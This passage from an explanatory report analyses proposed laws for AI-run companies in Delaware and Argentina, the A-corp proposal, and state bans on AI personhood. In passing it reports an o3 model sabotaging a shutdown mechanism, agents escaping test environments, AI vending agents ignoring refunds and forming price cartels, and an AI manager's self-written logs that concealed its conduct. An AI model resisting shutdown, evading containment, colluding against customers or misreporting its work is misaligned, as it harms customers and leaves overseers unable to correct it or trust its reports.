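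The indemnity rule makes this problem worse. The AIC must reimburse its member for amounts the member incurs in that role, unless the member breached its fiduciary duties or took an improper payout. The exceptions don't include failing to top up the capital. An LLC that had to pay in $1.95 million could claim that the AIC owed it the same amount, and that new liability would require another contribution. A judge would stop this cycle before long, but legislators could prevent it by capping the top-up duty at a stated sum and excluding it from the indemnity. The owner's duty would then resemble the fixed guarantee that banks ask of small companies.

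### Why its sponsors want it

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that AI agents will run businesses regardless of the law, and that without a legal way to operate in America they will move offshore or onto anonymous infrastructure. An AIC would give claimants an identifiable company with money in it, and the sandbox would give legislators evidence before they decided on anything permanent. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the subcommittee, said at its June meeting that the investment bank Morgan Stanley already gives AI agents access to stock trading platforms. Spotlight Delaware also reports that he thinks nobody is clearly accountable when such agents go wrong.

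Lawrence Cunningham, who directs a corporate governance centre at the University of Delaware, told WHYY that the state would be "irresponsible to ignore this", given how many companies form there. Company taxes and fees also bring the state more than $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue, and Spotlight Delaware quotes Patibanda-Sanchez calling a new entity "a huge benefit to our state's revenues". Each AIC would owe an annual tax of $1,000, which would be paid before its other debts if it became insolvent.

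### Is the shield too generous?

David Hoffman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, called the AIC "a solution in search of a problem" and worried about "outsourcing liability". Andrew Baker, of the University of California, expects "an overly generous liability shield" that lacks a well-developed reason, according to TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run*. State Representative Frank Burns told Delaware Public Media that the shield would encourage companies to use riskier models, which is a version of the judgment-proof problem.

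Patibanda-Sanchez replies, in WHYY's report, that the state is trying to define where liability falls, not to shield anyone from it. The draft law partly supports her. The invoice firm can already operate as an LLC, which needs no minimum capital, committee or log and can sell to individuals. An AIC would need all three and could not sell to individuals, and its owner might also face a very large top-up duty.

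But that comparison makes it hard to see why a careful founder would apply. Zeberkiewicz says the incentive is to test an autonomous company with a liability shield, but an LLC already provides most of that shield. The AIC adds protection against the instrument and agency arguments, and the sandbox adds exemptions from state rules. Firms that need that protection or those exemptions may therefore be overrepresented among applicants, so the committee has good reason to ask why each applicant doesn't simply form an LLC.

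How generous the shield is will depend heavily on the minimum capital amount. The draft would let the Secretary of State set it at $10,000 for every company, in which case Baker would be right. It would also let her set a minimum that rises with the harm a business could do, which would answer much of his criticism.

### Who gets in, and who lives next door

Christopher Bruner, a business law professor at the University of Georgia, told WHYY that Delaware has "no overarching regulatory plan" for the harm AI-run companies could cause, and that nobody knows whether the sandbox would admit hazardous businesses. The draft excludes only banks. When Spotlight Delaware asked Zeberkiewicz whether an AIC could run a small nuclear power plant, he said "fair enough" but didn't believe a company would do it. A nuclear plant would still need a federal licence, which Delaware cannot waive. A much more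 ordinary hazard would be a cold store beside a row of houses that uses ammonia as a refrigerant.

The nurse who lives across the street would receive no disclosure because she is not a counterparty. Applicants must describe the risks to people like her, but the test for approval mentions only whether counterparties would be safe if the experiment failed. The law would still treat her as knowing what is in the AIC's public filings.

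A disclosure would not have helped her much, because she could hardly have moved house. She needs the company or its owner to have money, and the draft could leave her worse off than existing law. JD Supra quotes a Delaware judge who explained that veil-piercing cases usually involve torts, where the victim had no chance to negotiate over the risk. If the cold store met the capital test, she could no longer reach its owner just by showing that it was the owner's instrument. Her best argument would be that $250,000 was never "sufficient capital" for a business that can injure a whole street. The draft does not define "sufficient", so a court would have to decide whether it means enough for a normal year or enough to cover the harm from the leak.

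Insurance would help her more than winning that argument, but the draft says only that an AIC "may" buy it, and its insurance clause concerns liability connected with being a member. The committee could require insurance as a condition of approval, and should do so for anything like the cold store. Insurers may need time to respond, since The D&O Diary's *Brave New World* describes the AIC as arguably an entirely new challenge for companies that insure directors and officers.

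### Can the logs be trusted?

The agent would write the record of its own conduct, and that record could be as unhelpful as Luna's log of the late opening. Griffith told Delaware Public Media that an attorney would review the logs, but the June text does not require this, so legislators would need to add the requirement.

The draft partly addresses this by requiring the owner to keep records that arise in the ordinary course of business, and it defines records to include everything the agent receives and produces. That should cover raw conversation logs like those that revealed Luna's forgotten attendance policy, but the draft doesn't require anyone to store a copy where the agent can't alter it.

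State Senator Stephanie Hansen raised a broader worry, telling WHYY that recent incidents of agents escaping their testing environments give her "a lot of pause". Callahan replied that those were technical sandboxes, meaning sealed computing environments, whereas Delaware's is a set of legal rules, and that the two differ like "a firewall and a fire code". The distinction is correct, but fire codes usually require inspections. Norm AI's executives acknowledge in background material obtained by WHYY that the behaviour of AI agents "may not be fully predictable".

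### The Comer letter

TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House oversight committee, wrote to Meyer about the proposal on October 26, 2026. Comer feared that the proposal could protect "powerful AI companies and their investors from responsibility for reckless harmful actions". According to WHYY's *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware's lack of transparency*, he also warned of regulatory capture, in which hidden interests use state rules to lock out competitors. He asked for documents by November 9, including "internal AI chat logs", going back to January 2025.

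His complaint about transparency has some merit. Norm AI is leading a partnership with the state to develop the framework, and Patibanda-Sanchez, who announced the partnership alongside Nay, would run the sandbox. Her department declined to tell WHYY whether the state was paying the company. Delaware Public Media later found that the state had paid Norm AI $10,000 for consulting in September. The sum is small, and Nay does not sit on the subcommittee. Zeberkiewicz's firm, Richards, Layton & Finger, points out that practising lawyers have always helped to write Delaware's company statutes. Meyer replied by asking why a Kentucky congressman was writing to him five days before an election.

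The election has since weakened Comer's position, because he will lose the chair when Democrats take control of the House on January 3, 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, 2026). Legal 500's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules* (2026) predicts that Congress will be far less likely to override state AI laws, but will hold more hearings and demand more documents. Burns thinks the greater danger for Delaware is that the federal government might one day take over company law altogether.

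### Where the bill stands

In late October, Griffith said that the full AI Commission still had questions about the draft and had not sent it to the governor or the legislature. On November 19, Quinn (2026) described it as still under consideration in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*. The draft's heading names the 153rd General Assembly, whose session had ended by July 1 (Delaware Public Media, *Delaware lawmakers mull state response to AI at national legislator conference*, 2026). A sponsor would therefore have to introduce it in the next session. Fasken expects the legislature to return to the draft in January 2027 (*AI In The Boardroom E5*, 2026).

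Because the bill imposes a tax, it needs the votes of three-fifths of all members in each chamber, or 25 of 41 representatives and 13 of 21 senators. If it passed and Meyer signed it in June 2027, the sandbox would have to open by that December.

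## What would Argentina's bills require?

Argentina is considering a far broader law than Delaware's temporary sandbox. President Javier Milei's government wants to make AI-run companies a permanent part of company law, open to any founder and allowed to sell to consumers. Its bill, Poder Ejecutivo Nacional's *Ley General de Sociedades* (2026), went to the Senate at the end of May 2026. The bill would replace a companies law from the 1970s, and only a few of its 277 articles concern AI.

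Deputy Marcela Pagano has written a rival bill for the lower house, the *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)*. She agrees that the old law needs modernising, and her bill would also let low-risk companies register within 24 hours. Her slogan is "Argentina 24 hours, but without phantom companies".

### Companies without staff

Under article 14 of the government's bill, a company of any type counts as an automated company if autonomous algorithms or AI agents carry on its business and it needs no employees or other "human resources" for its ordinary operation. It must declare this in its statute, the document that sets out its internal rules, and include the word "Automatizada" in its name. It is liable with its own assets for any harm its systems cause to others. The article doesn't mention fault, so a customer apparently wouldn't have to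 show that anyone was careless.

This definition depends on who does the work, whereas an AI-run firm is defined by who makes the decisions. Andon Market would not qualify, because its AI manager supervises human shop staff, but a business with human managers and no other staff might qualify. In a Reuters report carried by CNA, Diego Duprat, a law professor who co-wrote the bill, gave cashier-less supermarkets as an existing example.

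Not having the label would change little for a company under the government's bill, but it matters more under Pagano's, which attaches several duties to the label. Her article 18 covers companies that algorithms run "totally or partially" without human employees for everyday tasks, so a founder might avoid those duties by hiring one shop assistant.

### Could AI agents sit on the board?

News reports differ on how far the government's bill goes. CNA reports that an automated company would need a human administrator to oversee it. iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial* cites computer scientists at the University of Buenos Aires who read the original text as allowing boards made up of AI agents.

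The text supports the first reading. Article 88 entrusts a company's administration to one or more "human or legal persons", and an AI agent is neither. Under article 92, a legal person in that post must name one human to do the job. Article 102 lets administrators use AI to make decisions, but they remain liable and must configure and supervise the system. The published version is headed "preliminary draft", but its article numbers fit those in Senado de Corrientes' *Resolución Nº 14*, a provincial senate's defence of its powers against the bill, so it is very probably the text that the national Senate received.

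A founder could still argue that article 88 is only a default and give the board seats to AI agents, much as Bayern treats the deadlines for LLCs without members as defaults. Article 2 lets a company's statute replace any of the bill's rules that isn't mandatory, and in doubtful cases it treats a rule as a default. The argument looks weak, because the bill also makes administrators pay for harm they cause through carelessness, and an AI agent owns nothing to pay with. A sentence in the bill declaring article 88 mandatory would settle the matter.

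The practical difference may be small, because an administrator could lawfully let the agent make every decision and the bill does not specify how much supervision is enough.

### Pagano's resident human

Pagano's bill is more specific about who must answer for an automated company. Article 21 requires every such company to have, at all times, at least one human resident in Argentina who answers for the lawful operation of its systems and for its obligations to consumers, workers and the tax authorities. If the post stays empty for 30 days, the administrators and owners who tolerated the vacancy become personally liable for debts that arise during it. They regain their protection when they fill the post, but only for later debts.

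Article 22 requires insurance against harm to third parties once a company exceeds a size or risk threshold, which the government would set by regulation. Article 23 requires records that let a court or regulator reconstruct important automated decisions. Like Delaware's draft, it does not require anyone to keep those records where the agent can't alter them.

Article 20 creates a voluntary register of critical algorithms. If a company lists its systems and keeps the entries current, courts will presume that its responsible human was diligent unless someone proves otherwise. This presumption is generous, since an entry identifies a system without showing that anyone tested it.

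### A lender that overcharges its customers

Suppose an automated company in Buenos Aires makes small loans. Its agent misreads a clause in the loan contract and overcharges 2,000 borrowers by $50 a month each from January to May, a total of $500,000. The lender has $40,000. The founder owns all the shares, and a friend of hers is the administrator.

Under the government's bill, the borrowers would sue the company. If the company has no physical office, it must register an electronic address, and papers sent there bind it even if no one reads them. The borrowers would win and share the $40,000, so each would recover $20 of the $250 they lost.

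They could then sue the friend for the remaining $460,000, and could find him through the registry, which would have his name and an address for legal papers. But administrators are liable only for fault, and under article 101 they do not guarantee the company's debts. He has probably breached his duty to supervise the system if he never looked at a bill in five months, but he owes nothing if he checked a sensible sample every month and still missed the error.

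The founder is safer. A court could pierce the veil if she used the company to break the law or frustrate other people's rights, and the borrowers would not have to prove that she intended harm. They could argue that nobody should lend to 2,000 people through a company with $40,000. However, the bill tells courts to apply this exception narrowly, and article 30 lets owners set a company's capital at any amount.

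Under Pagano's bill, the lender would also need a responsible human, say an accountant in Córdoba, who would have to answer to the court. It is less clear whether she would have to pay. Article 21 makes her answer for the company's obligations to consumers, which could mean she owes the whole $460,000 even if she acted diligently. But the bill's presumption of diligence would be pointless if diligence were no defence, so a court would probably hold her liable only if she was at fault.

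Insurance could make the biggest difference to the borrowers. Besides the general rule in article 22, article 31 lets the authorities require financial businesses to have capital, a guarantee or insurance. If the authorities required $500,000 of insurance and the policy covered overcharging, the borrowers could recover everything. If they exempted small lenders, the borrowers would still have only $40,000 to share.

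Suppose the accountant resigns on March 31 and the founder knowingly leaves the post empty. The overcharges in April and May come to $200,000, and the founder would owe it personally. The suspension of limited liability starts only after 30 days, but the wording seems to make it retroactive to the first day of the vacancy. The government's bill has rules for replacing a missing administrator, but it does not suspend the owner's limited liability while the post is vacant.

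| | Government's bill | Pagano's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Company pays | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Insurer pays | Nothing, unless the lender chose to insure | Up to $460,000, if regulations require cover |
| Careful human pays | Nothing | Probably nothing |
| Careless human pays | Up to $460,000 | Up to $460,000 |
| Founder pays if the post is empty in April and May | Nothing extra | Up to $200,000 |
| Who answers in court | The company, and its administrator if the borrowers sue him | The company and its resident human |

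The vacancy rule is a good idea because it puts the owner's money at risk if the post is empty, and filling the post is cheap and easy to check. Its weakness is that anyone resident in Argentina can fill it. The founder could appoint a cousin who has no savings and has never seen the software, and borrowers could then sue the cousin but wouldn't get paid.

Pagano's bill also covers insolvency. Article 49 calls for the digital wallets and keys needed to liquidate the company to be traceable and available. That would help if the lender's agent held its money in cryptocurrency, but a court could not obtain the keys if nobody had them.

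### DAOs with named members

Both bills offer DAOs limited liability in exchange for giving up anonymity. Under the government's version, a DAO needs at least one human legal representative, so a regulator suing it would not have to serve papers through a chat box, as the CFTC did with Ooki. The DAO must register the public address of its smart contract and a digital fingerprint of the code, and report any replacement within 30 days. Its software must prevent anyone from acquiring tokens without an identity check. The registry can strike off a DAO that fails to comply. The DAO pays from its own assets for harm, including harm that its code causes automatically.

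Ricardo Mihura Estrada, a former president of Bitcoin Argentina, told Reuters that he thought the blockchain world would have difficulty adopting these rules. According to CNA, a representative of Milei's press office replied that anonymous DAOs may continue to operate outside the regime but will not get its legal benefits.

Pagano's bill would do more to discourage DAOs from staying outside. Under article 27, if a DAO operates anonymously, with no contact person and no identifiable owners, everyone who governed it in practice or benefited from it would be personally liable without limit, although finding them would be difficult. The Lido ruling relied on investors' participation in governance, whereas article 27 would also cover a passive investor who only took profits.

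The government's bill would dissolve a DAO that permanently loses access to its code through no fault of its members. This ground for dissolution apparently would not apply if members destroyed their keys on purpose, as the developers of Tornado Cash did. Legislators should reverse this, since deliberately making code uncontrollable is the greater danger.

### The Senate debate

Milei promoted the bill in the Financial Times in June as a home for "non-human corporations", and the historian Yuval Noah Harari warned that it could weaken accountability. The government hopes to attract investment, but CNA reports that no company had committed any tied to the bill by early July. María Gisele Cano, a corporate lawyer, had received more than a dozen inquiries from entrepreneurs.

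The bill then stalled until the ruling party revived the committee debate on August 11, according to Ybarra's *Senado* (2026). It drew criticism at the hearings. ANDigital's *Drástica advertencia por la nueva Ley General de Sociedades* (2026) quotes the company-law specialist Ricardo Nissen calling the bill "the consecration of trickery". According to Minutouno's *No hay imputación sin personas*, a judge and a prosecutor warned senators that the law cannot hold anyone responsible without an identifiable human. The UIA, the country's main industrial association, asked senators to drop automated companies and DAOs from the bill.

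Federico Sturzenegger, the deregulation minister, replied that automated companies would be subject to all the liability rules for ordinary corporations. Alejandro Ramírez, head of the national companies inspectorate, argued that DAOs already operate without specific rules and that the state can either regulate them or ignore them, as Infobae's *El Senado se prepara para el último tramo de sesiones ordinarias* (2026) reports.

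The bill's text partly supports Sturzenegger, because it does put a human in the structure. Critics make a stronger point when they call that person a façade, as Minutouno's *Sociedades automatizadas y DAOs en la mira* describes. The bill partly answers this objection by treating anyone who habitually takes an active part in management as an administrator, whatever their title. That would cover a founder who runs the lender while her friend serves as a front, but probably not one who leaves everything to the agent.

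In August Patricia Bullrich, who leads the ruling party in the Senate, announced amendments. El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) quotes her promising firmer liability with "physical" people responsible, but also describes her as wanting at least one legal person on the administration who is competent to control the automated systems. The first rule could bring the bill close to Pagano's. The second would add only a test of competence, because Article 88 already requires a human or legal person as administrator.

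The amendments had still not appeared when more than 30 civil society organisations wrote to Bullrich in September. Micaela Sánchez Malcolm, a former public innovation secretary, told C5N that the groups wanted the Senate to delete article 14 and the DAO chapter and to change article 102 (C5N's *Distintas ONGs piden frenar las sociedades automatizadas*). Deleting article 14 could backfire, because companies could still let AI make their decisions under article 102, but customers would lose the warning in the company's name and the clearest statement that the company must pay for harm its software causes.

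By early October the bill was on "stand by", and staff in two ruling-party offices told Infobae that some of their legislators disliked it. The ordinary session closed on November 30. Milei called extraordinary sessions for December 1 to 31, but Congress may deal only with the eleven items on his list, and neither company bill is among them, according to Ámbito's *Por decreto, Javier Milei convocó a sesiones extraordinarias* (2026). The list includes another of Sturzenegger's projects, a plan to repeal more than 70 rules he considers obsolete, according to El Litoral's *Con Presupuesto y reforma electoral en la mira* (2026). Unless Milei extends the list or calls further sessions, both company bills must wait for the next ordinary session, which opens on March 1, 2027.

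## Should AI-run firms have their own legal form, or be banned?

Delaware and Argentina would write AI-run firms into company law. Others would keep AI inside ordinary companies and hold humans responsible for what it does, and some would ban AI-run firms altogether. *How to Count AIs*, by the law professors Yonathan Arbel and Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, makes the most detailed case for a new legal form. It proposes the A-corp, a company owned by humans and run by AIs. The paper begins with the difficulty of telling which AI did something.

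### Which AI did it?

Suppose you ask an AI assistant to speed up your home internet. It starts 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends cheap open-source agents to examine nearby routers. Three months later, the FBI visits you because your home connection has been using a defence contractor's network. The open-source agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the copy that approved the connection.

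Arbel, Goldstein and Salib use this story to separate two problems. The first, "thin" identity, is working out which human is behind an AI's action. A court has to know that before it can ask whether the human was careless, much as a bank has to know who its customers are before it can spot a money launderer.

"Thick" identity concerns which AI acted, with an AI defined as something that lasts over time and pursues a fairly consistent set of goals. This matters if the law wants to influence the AI's own behaviour, because penalising the wrong AI deters nothing. The paper compares the problem to identical twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna is blamed for whatever either of them does. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't restrain Betty. If each twin is content as long as one of them gets her way, the law has to punish both.

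Finding the human owner is not enough, because owners use agents to avoid supervising every decision and so often cannot prevent a particular harm. Similarly, a supermarket may have to pay for an employee's wrongs, but the law also holds the employee liable, because he knows what he is planning and can easily stop himself.

Software has no body that a court could use to tell one AI from another. Andon Market's AI manager, Luna, kept its name and job through two changes of model, and it is debatable whether it was still the same agent. The A-corp is meant to avoid that question by treating the company as the party that acts, owns money and pays.

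### How an A-corp would work

An A-corp would have legal personality, as an LLC does. It would have to disclose its human owners, which many states do not require of LLCs. It would act through a cryptographic key, a secret code that lets software sign a message so that anyone can check the signature and nobody without the code can forge it.

The owner would give the master key to an AI manager. The manager could issue limited permissions, called tokens, to other AIs. One AI might be allowed to read the company's email but not spend money, while another could make purchases of up to $100. Before agreeing to a deal, a supplier's computer would check that the token covered it.

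Anything signed with a valid key or token would count as the company's own act. The A-corp could not argue that a helper had acted on its own, because the helper would not legally be a separate agent. Delaware's draft would put a greater burden on suppliers, who would have to check an AIC's stated purpose. With a token, a supplier could check the agent's authority in under a second.

However, the A-corp rule is harsh on a firm that loses its key. The bZx hacker used a stolen key to take money, and a thief with an A-corp's master key could apparently also sign contracts in its name.

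A victim could use the signature to find the company and the company's registration to find its owner, which would solve the thin problem for any AI that uses the system. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib doubt that enough would do so voluntarily, because some people cannot check an AI's credentials, such as a pedestrian hit by a vehicle, and others, such as money launderers, would prefer not to. So they think the law should eventually require AI agents to act through registered A-corps when they do anything significant in public, and require businesses to check the agents' credentials.

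### Why the AIs in charge might share goals

The paper's solution to the thick problem is more ambitious. Nobody would need to look inside the company and count the AIs, because they would sort themselves into a coherent group. The argument has six steps:

1. An AI agent pursues goals, and almost any goal takes resources, such as money, licences and above all computing power.
2. The A-corp owns those resources, and whoever holds the master key decides how to use them.
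3. Courts take resources away from an A-corp that breaks a contract or injures someone.
4. The keyholder therefore has reason to share full control only with AIs that have the same goals. Any other AI might spend the money on something else or run up damages.
5. Companies whose keyholders choose badly run out of money and close.
6. In the companies that survive, the AIs with real power share a set of goals, so the threat of damages influences the company as a whole.

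Suppose the agent running the invoice-checking firm, which has $9,000, is considering a helper. With full control of the account, the helper would earn the firm an extra $500 this month, but there is a 10% chance that it would drain the account. The expected loss of $900 exceeds the gain. With a $100 spending limit, the helper would earn only $300 extra, but the expected loss would fall to $10, so limited access is the better choice. If months of good work reduced the chance of theft to 1%, the expected loss from full control would fall to $90, and full control would be worth granting.

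Human firms work in a similar way. Founders choose partners who share their plans, but they can hire a stock clerk who doesn't share them, because the clerk cannot empty the company's bank account. The argument in *How to Count AIs* requires only software that adjusts its behaviour to reach a goal, and the paper makes no claim that AIs are conscious. Each step of the argument could still fail in practice.

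### Do agents protect their resources?

The vending simulations offer some support, since Claude Opus 5 ignored refund emails when it saw no clear penalty. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib have also built an online simulation in which sceptics can watch language models respond to changing legal incentives.

But the vending agents had instructions to maximise a bank balance, so it isn't surprising that money influenced them. Claudius also ran a shop, but it was so careless with money that it would be hard to deter with fines. Newer models are much better at business, so this objection is weaker than it was in 2025.

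An A-corp's profits belong to its human owner, who can withdraw them. The paper acknowledges in a footnote that an owner who disliked the AI's private goals might take out all the money and close the company. It suggests that owners might instead let successful AIs use some of the company's assets for their own ends, as a sort of salary. An owner who wants a shop run cheaply may not find that attractive. If the AI has no private goals and does what the owner asks, the threat of damages works mainly through the owner, and thick identity is much less necessary.

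It is also unclear whether an AI would treat its company's survival as its own. The paper cites 2025 experiments by Palisade Research, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when the researchers told them that no other copy existed. This suggests that at least some models take their copies into account, and that a sentence in the instructions can change what a model protects. An AI running a company may therefore not always try to protect the company itself.

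### Can an agent recognise a disloyal helper?

An exact copy probably shares the original's goals, but a copy with different instructions may not. In the paper's example, one copy of Claude is told to book a flight to Istanbul and another to book one to Copenhagen. The first could start by letting the second only research taxi prices, then give it more authority as it proved reliable.

The office shop suggests that this would be difficult, because Claudius and its AI chief executive ran on the same model and shared many blind spots. The helpers most likely to share a manager's goals may therefore be the worst at noticing its mistakes, so an A-corp that trusted only close copies of its manager would be badly supervised.

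Signing keys would prevent some failures. The customer who persuaded Claudius that a man named Mihir had won an election to run the business could not have produced a valid signature for him. But Claudius could still be persuaded to sign a bad order. If Mihir had asked for a 90% discount instead of control of the business, Claudius could have signed the order itself.

### Does selection work fast enough?

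Markets eliminate bad firms slowly. Andon Market lost $38,814 in its first five months, or about $7,800 a month, and at that rate its remaining $61,186 would last almost eight months more. Luna changes models so often that a different model would probably be running the shop by the time the money ran out.

Each failure can also leave victims without compensation. As badly run firms fail, AI developers and owners might learn, but only after a few ammonia leaks, not to let an agent silence pressure alarms.

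Markets also select for profit, so they favour good behaviour only if bad behaviour costs firms money. A firm with too few assets to pay court judgments might gamble with its customers' money, and the firms that won such gambles would survive. The paper relies on veil piercing to hold owners liable when an A-corp has too little capital, but that remedy is too uncertain, so an A-corp law would need its own capital or insurance rules.

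The paper also considers whether A-corps might behave well until they were rich enough to turn against people. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib reply that courts could confiscate a rogue company's assets, and that other A-corps would help stop it because they profit from orderly trade. The price cartels in the vending simulation give some reason to doubt that other A-corps would help, because AI-run firms with a common interest may cooperate against their customers instead of against a rogue.

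These objections don't defeat the case for thin identity, because signed actions and a disclosed owner would help victims even if the AIs inside the company never formed a coherent group. But an ordinary LLC already owns property and pays damages, so the pressures in the six-step argument apply to it too. Legislators could require signatures and disclosure from any LLC that lets AI make its decisions, without creating an A-corp.

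### Milei, Harari and Suleyman

The public argument over a new legal form began on June 4, 2026, when Argentina's President Milei and his deregulation minister, Federico Sturzenegger, published an article in the Financial Times. According to Buenos Aires Times' *Milei promises tech firms new laws and ‘unregulated’ AI in Argentina* (2026), they compared their "non-human corporation" to the Dutch East India Company of 1602, which they credited with introducing limited liability. They hoped Buenos Aires would become for AI what Amsterdam was for sailing ships.

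Their main argument, which PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* attributes to Milei, was that limited liability is a precondition for companies whose AI systems exercise independent judgment in unpredictable environments. Investors would probably be reluctant to risk their homes on such a company. But Argentina's ordinary companies already offer them limited liability, and the same unpredictability gives customers and neighbours a reason to want more protection.

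Yuval Noah Harari replied in the same newspaper four days later. La Nación's *Yuval Harari cuestionó a Milei por su iniciativa* (2026) gives long extracts in Spanish. Harari argued that a human chief executive fears bankruptcy for the company and, even more, prison for herself. He argued that an AI chief executive would fear only bankruptcy, would be very good at finding legal loopholes, and would presumably do anything to survive if it faced bankruptcy.

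Harari's larger worry was political. He wrote that legal personhood would give AI agents "a master key" to financial, economic and political systems, according to the Buenos Aires Times' *Milei defends unregulated AI push after warning from historian Yuval Noah Harari* (2026). He pointed out that the Dutch East India Company burned the port of Jayakarta in 1619 and replaced it with Batavia, the seat of its Asian empire.

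Milei answered Harari on June 18 in Presidencia de la Nación's *Legal personhood for AI companies* (2026), arguing that Harari had contradicted himself. Milei reasoned that if bankruptcy is death for an AI company, its AI has more to lose than a human executive who risks prison, so it should be more careful to obey the law.

Milei's argument works for a healthy company with a lot to lose and Harari's for one that is about to fail, so they are probably describing different companies. Suppose an automated lender has $10,000 in the bank and a $30,000 bill due on Friday. If it stays honest, it will close. If it defrauds its customers, it has a 40% chance of raising the money and a 60% chance of getting caught and closing anyway. An agent that cared only about the company's survival would choose fraud. A human manager might refuse, because she can find another job after a bankruptcy but could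 go to prison for the fraud. Creditors of AI-run firms therefore have more reason than most creditors to want someone to intervene before the money runs out.

Milei also argued that greater risk strengthens the case for legal personhood, because victims need identifiable assets to claim against. He would rather have "a net worth against which I can establish claim" than no protection. The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) reports the related argument that a defined legal category gives regulators a named structure to deal with instead of unaccountable software.

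A named company is easier to sue than a program with no owner, but Milei's bill lets owners set the company's capital as low as they like.

His answer about Jayakarta is better. The Dutch East India Company had an army and could sign treaties because the state had granted it those powers, and nobody proposes granting them to an AI-run firm. Harari's concern about lobbying and campaign donations remains. In the United States, the Supreme Court's 2010 *Citizens United* decision already protects independent political spending by corporations, and an AI-run LLC could try to rely on it without any new legal form.

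Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, sided with Harari. He wrote that AI agents deserve no more legal standing than a laptop and that developers should resist any illusion that their systems are almost persons, according to The Next Web. This is a good objection to letting software own property in its own name. It has less force against an A-corp or an Argentine automated company, because the company would be the legal person and would own the software much as it owns its laptops. The objection applies more strongly to Delaware's draft, which would treat the agent itself as a "person" for some purposes.

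### Keeping people accountable

In *Should AIs be people too?*, Brakel (2026) argues for treating AI systems as tools and holding their makers responsible. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, published the piece. Brakel's main worry is that a company could set up an AI entity to take risks it would not take itself, then let the entity fail when something went wrong. He also notes that AI systems, unlike rivers or companies, can multiply into millions of near-identical copies overnight, which would cause serious trouble if each had a vote or a right to free speech.

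The copying argument concerns political rights that neither Delaware nor Argentina proposes to give to software. The worry about liability is more relevant, though companies can already use an underfunded subsidiary in the same way. Brakel overstates existing law when he writes that an identifiable human director stands behind every corporate decision, since LLCs don't need directors.

He also cites a June 2026 poll in which 77% of registered American voters said AI should always be a tool under human control, while 11% said advanced systems should eventually be eligible for rights or personhood. A voter could give the first answer and still not object to a shop with an AI manager and a human owner.

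California has taken a step in this direction. Under a law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025, a developer cannot defend a lawsuit by claiming that its AI caused the harm autonomously, according to Random Lengths News' *Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Bills to Protect Children Online From AI* (2025). The law removes a bad excuse without creating a new kind of company. It would have helped the nurse only a little, because she would still have had to prove her case and find a defendant with enough money to pay damages.

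Legislators could go further and require every LLC to have a human manager, as Delaware requires every corporation to have a human director. That would give somebody a reason to pay attention to what the firm does. *How to Count AIs* rightly objects that even a careful human cannot monitor every decision, but a manager could still check the insurance, limit what the agent controls and read any summons. The greater danger is that founders would appoint a figurehead, such as the cousin who could fill the post under Pagano's bill. A human manager protects other people only if she has real power over the agent and stands to lose something if it causes harm.

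### What have American states banned?

Idaho passed a law denying AI legal personhood in 2022, followed by North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) listed similar bills pending in Ohio, Tennessee, South Carolina, Washington and Missouri in June 2026. Oklahoma's House passed another by 94 votes to 2 in March, but LegiList's *HB 3546* (2026) records no action on it after April 21.

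Several of these bills have little to do with business. Washington's bill followed a local vote to give a river legal rights and would deny legal status to AI, weather and astronomical objects. The South Carolina and Missouri bills use the same list of eleven forbidden categories. Cody Maynard, who sponsored Oklahoma's bill, said AI should have no more rights than a hammer, according to SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*. He also wanted to stop companies from shifting blame for accidents onto AI.

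A ban on AI personhood does not stop AI-run firms from operating through companies. Oklahoma's bill states that it would not affect the legal status of corporations, according to BillTrack50.

Ohio's House Bill 469, which has not passed, comes closer to a ban. According to Strohacker (2025) in *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*, it would stop AI systems from holding a leadership position in a business, owning property or bearing liability. Evans (2025), in *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood*, describes its purpose as outlawing the defence that "the AI did it".

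Even this bill might not cover the invoice firm, whose agent holds no title and runs the company through its operating agreement. Ohio could forbid that arrangement too, but it would have to decide how much human involvement is enough. A rule requiring human approval would not stop a founder from approving contracts without reading them.

The Regulatory Review also criticises the state laws because none has an expiry date or a procedure for reconsidering the question as the science of AI develops. It suggests requiring legislators to renew such laws after ten years. The same requirement would be sensible for a ban on AI-run firms, since the evidence on how these firms behave is barely two years old.

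### Would banned firms move elsewhere?

Lynn LoPucki's *Algorithmic Entities* argues that companies without human controllers are dangerous and explains why banning them would be hard. A company can move its registration from one state or country to another quickly and cheaply, and governments compete for registrations because they earn fees from them. If Ohio banned AI-run firms, their founders could register them somewhere that allows them and keep trading in Ohio. LoPucki therefore thinks it is virtually impossible for any one government to regulate who or what controls a company.

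Delaware changes its company law when important customers threaten to leave. Companies pay the state $2 billion or more each year, and other states want some of that money. Tesla moved its registration to Texas in 2024 after a Delaware judge struck down Elon Musk's pay package. In March 2025 Delaware made it harder for shareholders to challenge deals involving a controlling owner, but the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz still announced a move to Nevada that July.

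There is less evidence of a race to attract AI-run firms. At $1,000 a year per AIC, Delaware would need 20,000 of them to increase its income from companies by 1%, and a sandbox with a ten-member committee will admit far fewer. The draft is also stricter than Delaware's existing LLC law, whereas a simple race to the bottom would produce looser rules.

Argentina's government does talk about a race, and Sturzenegger has said that Europe risks losing its AI industry if it doesn't change its company law, according to osna.fm's *Argentina Plans Legal Framework for Humanless AI Companies*. But Argentina's bill had attracted no committed investment by early July. Founders can already choose permissive forms, such as Wyoming's LLCs for DAOs and a similar form in the Marshall Islands that Mentat's *The human-optional corporation* mentions. They may see little reason to wait for a special form when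 an ordinary LLC is enough.

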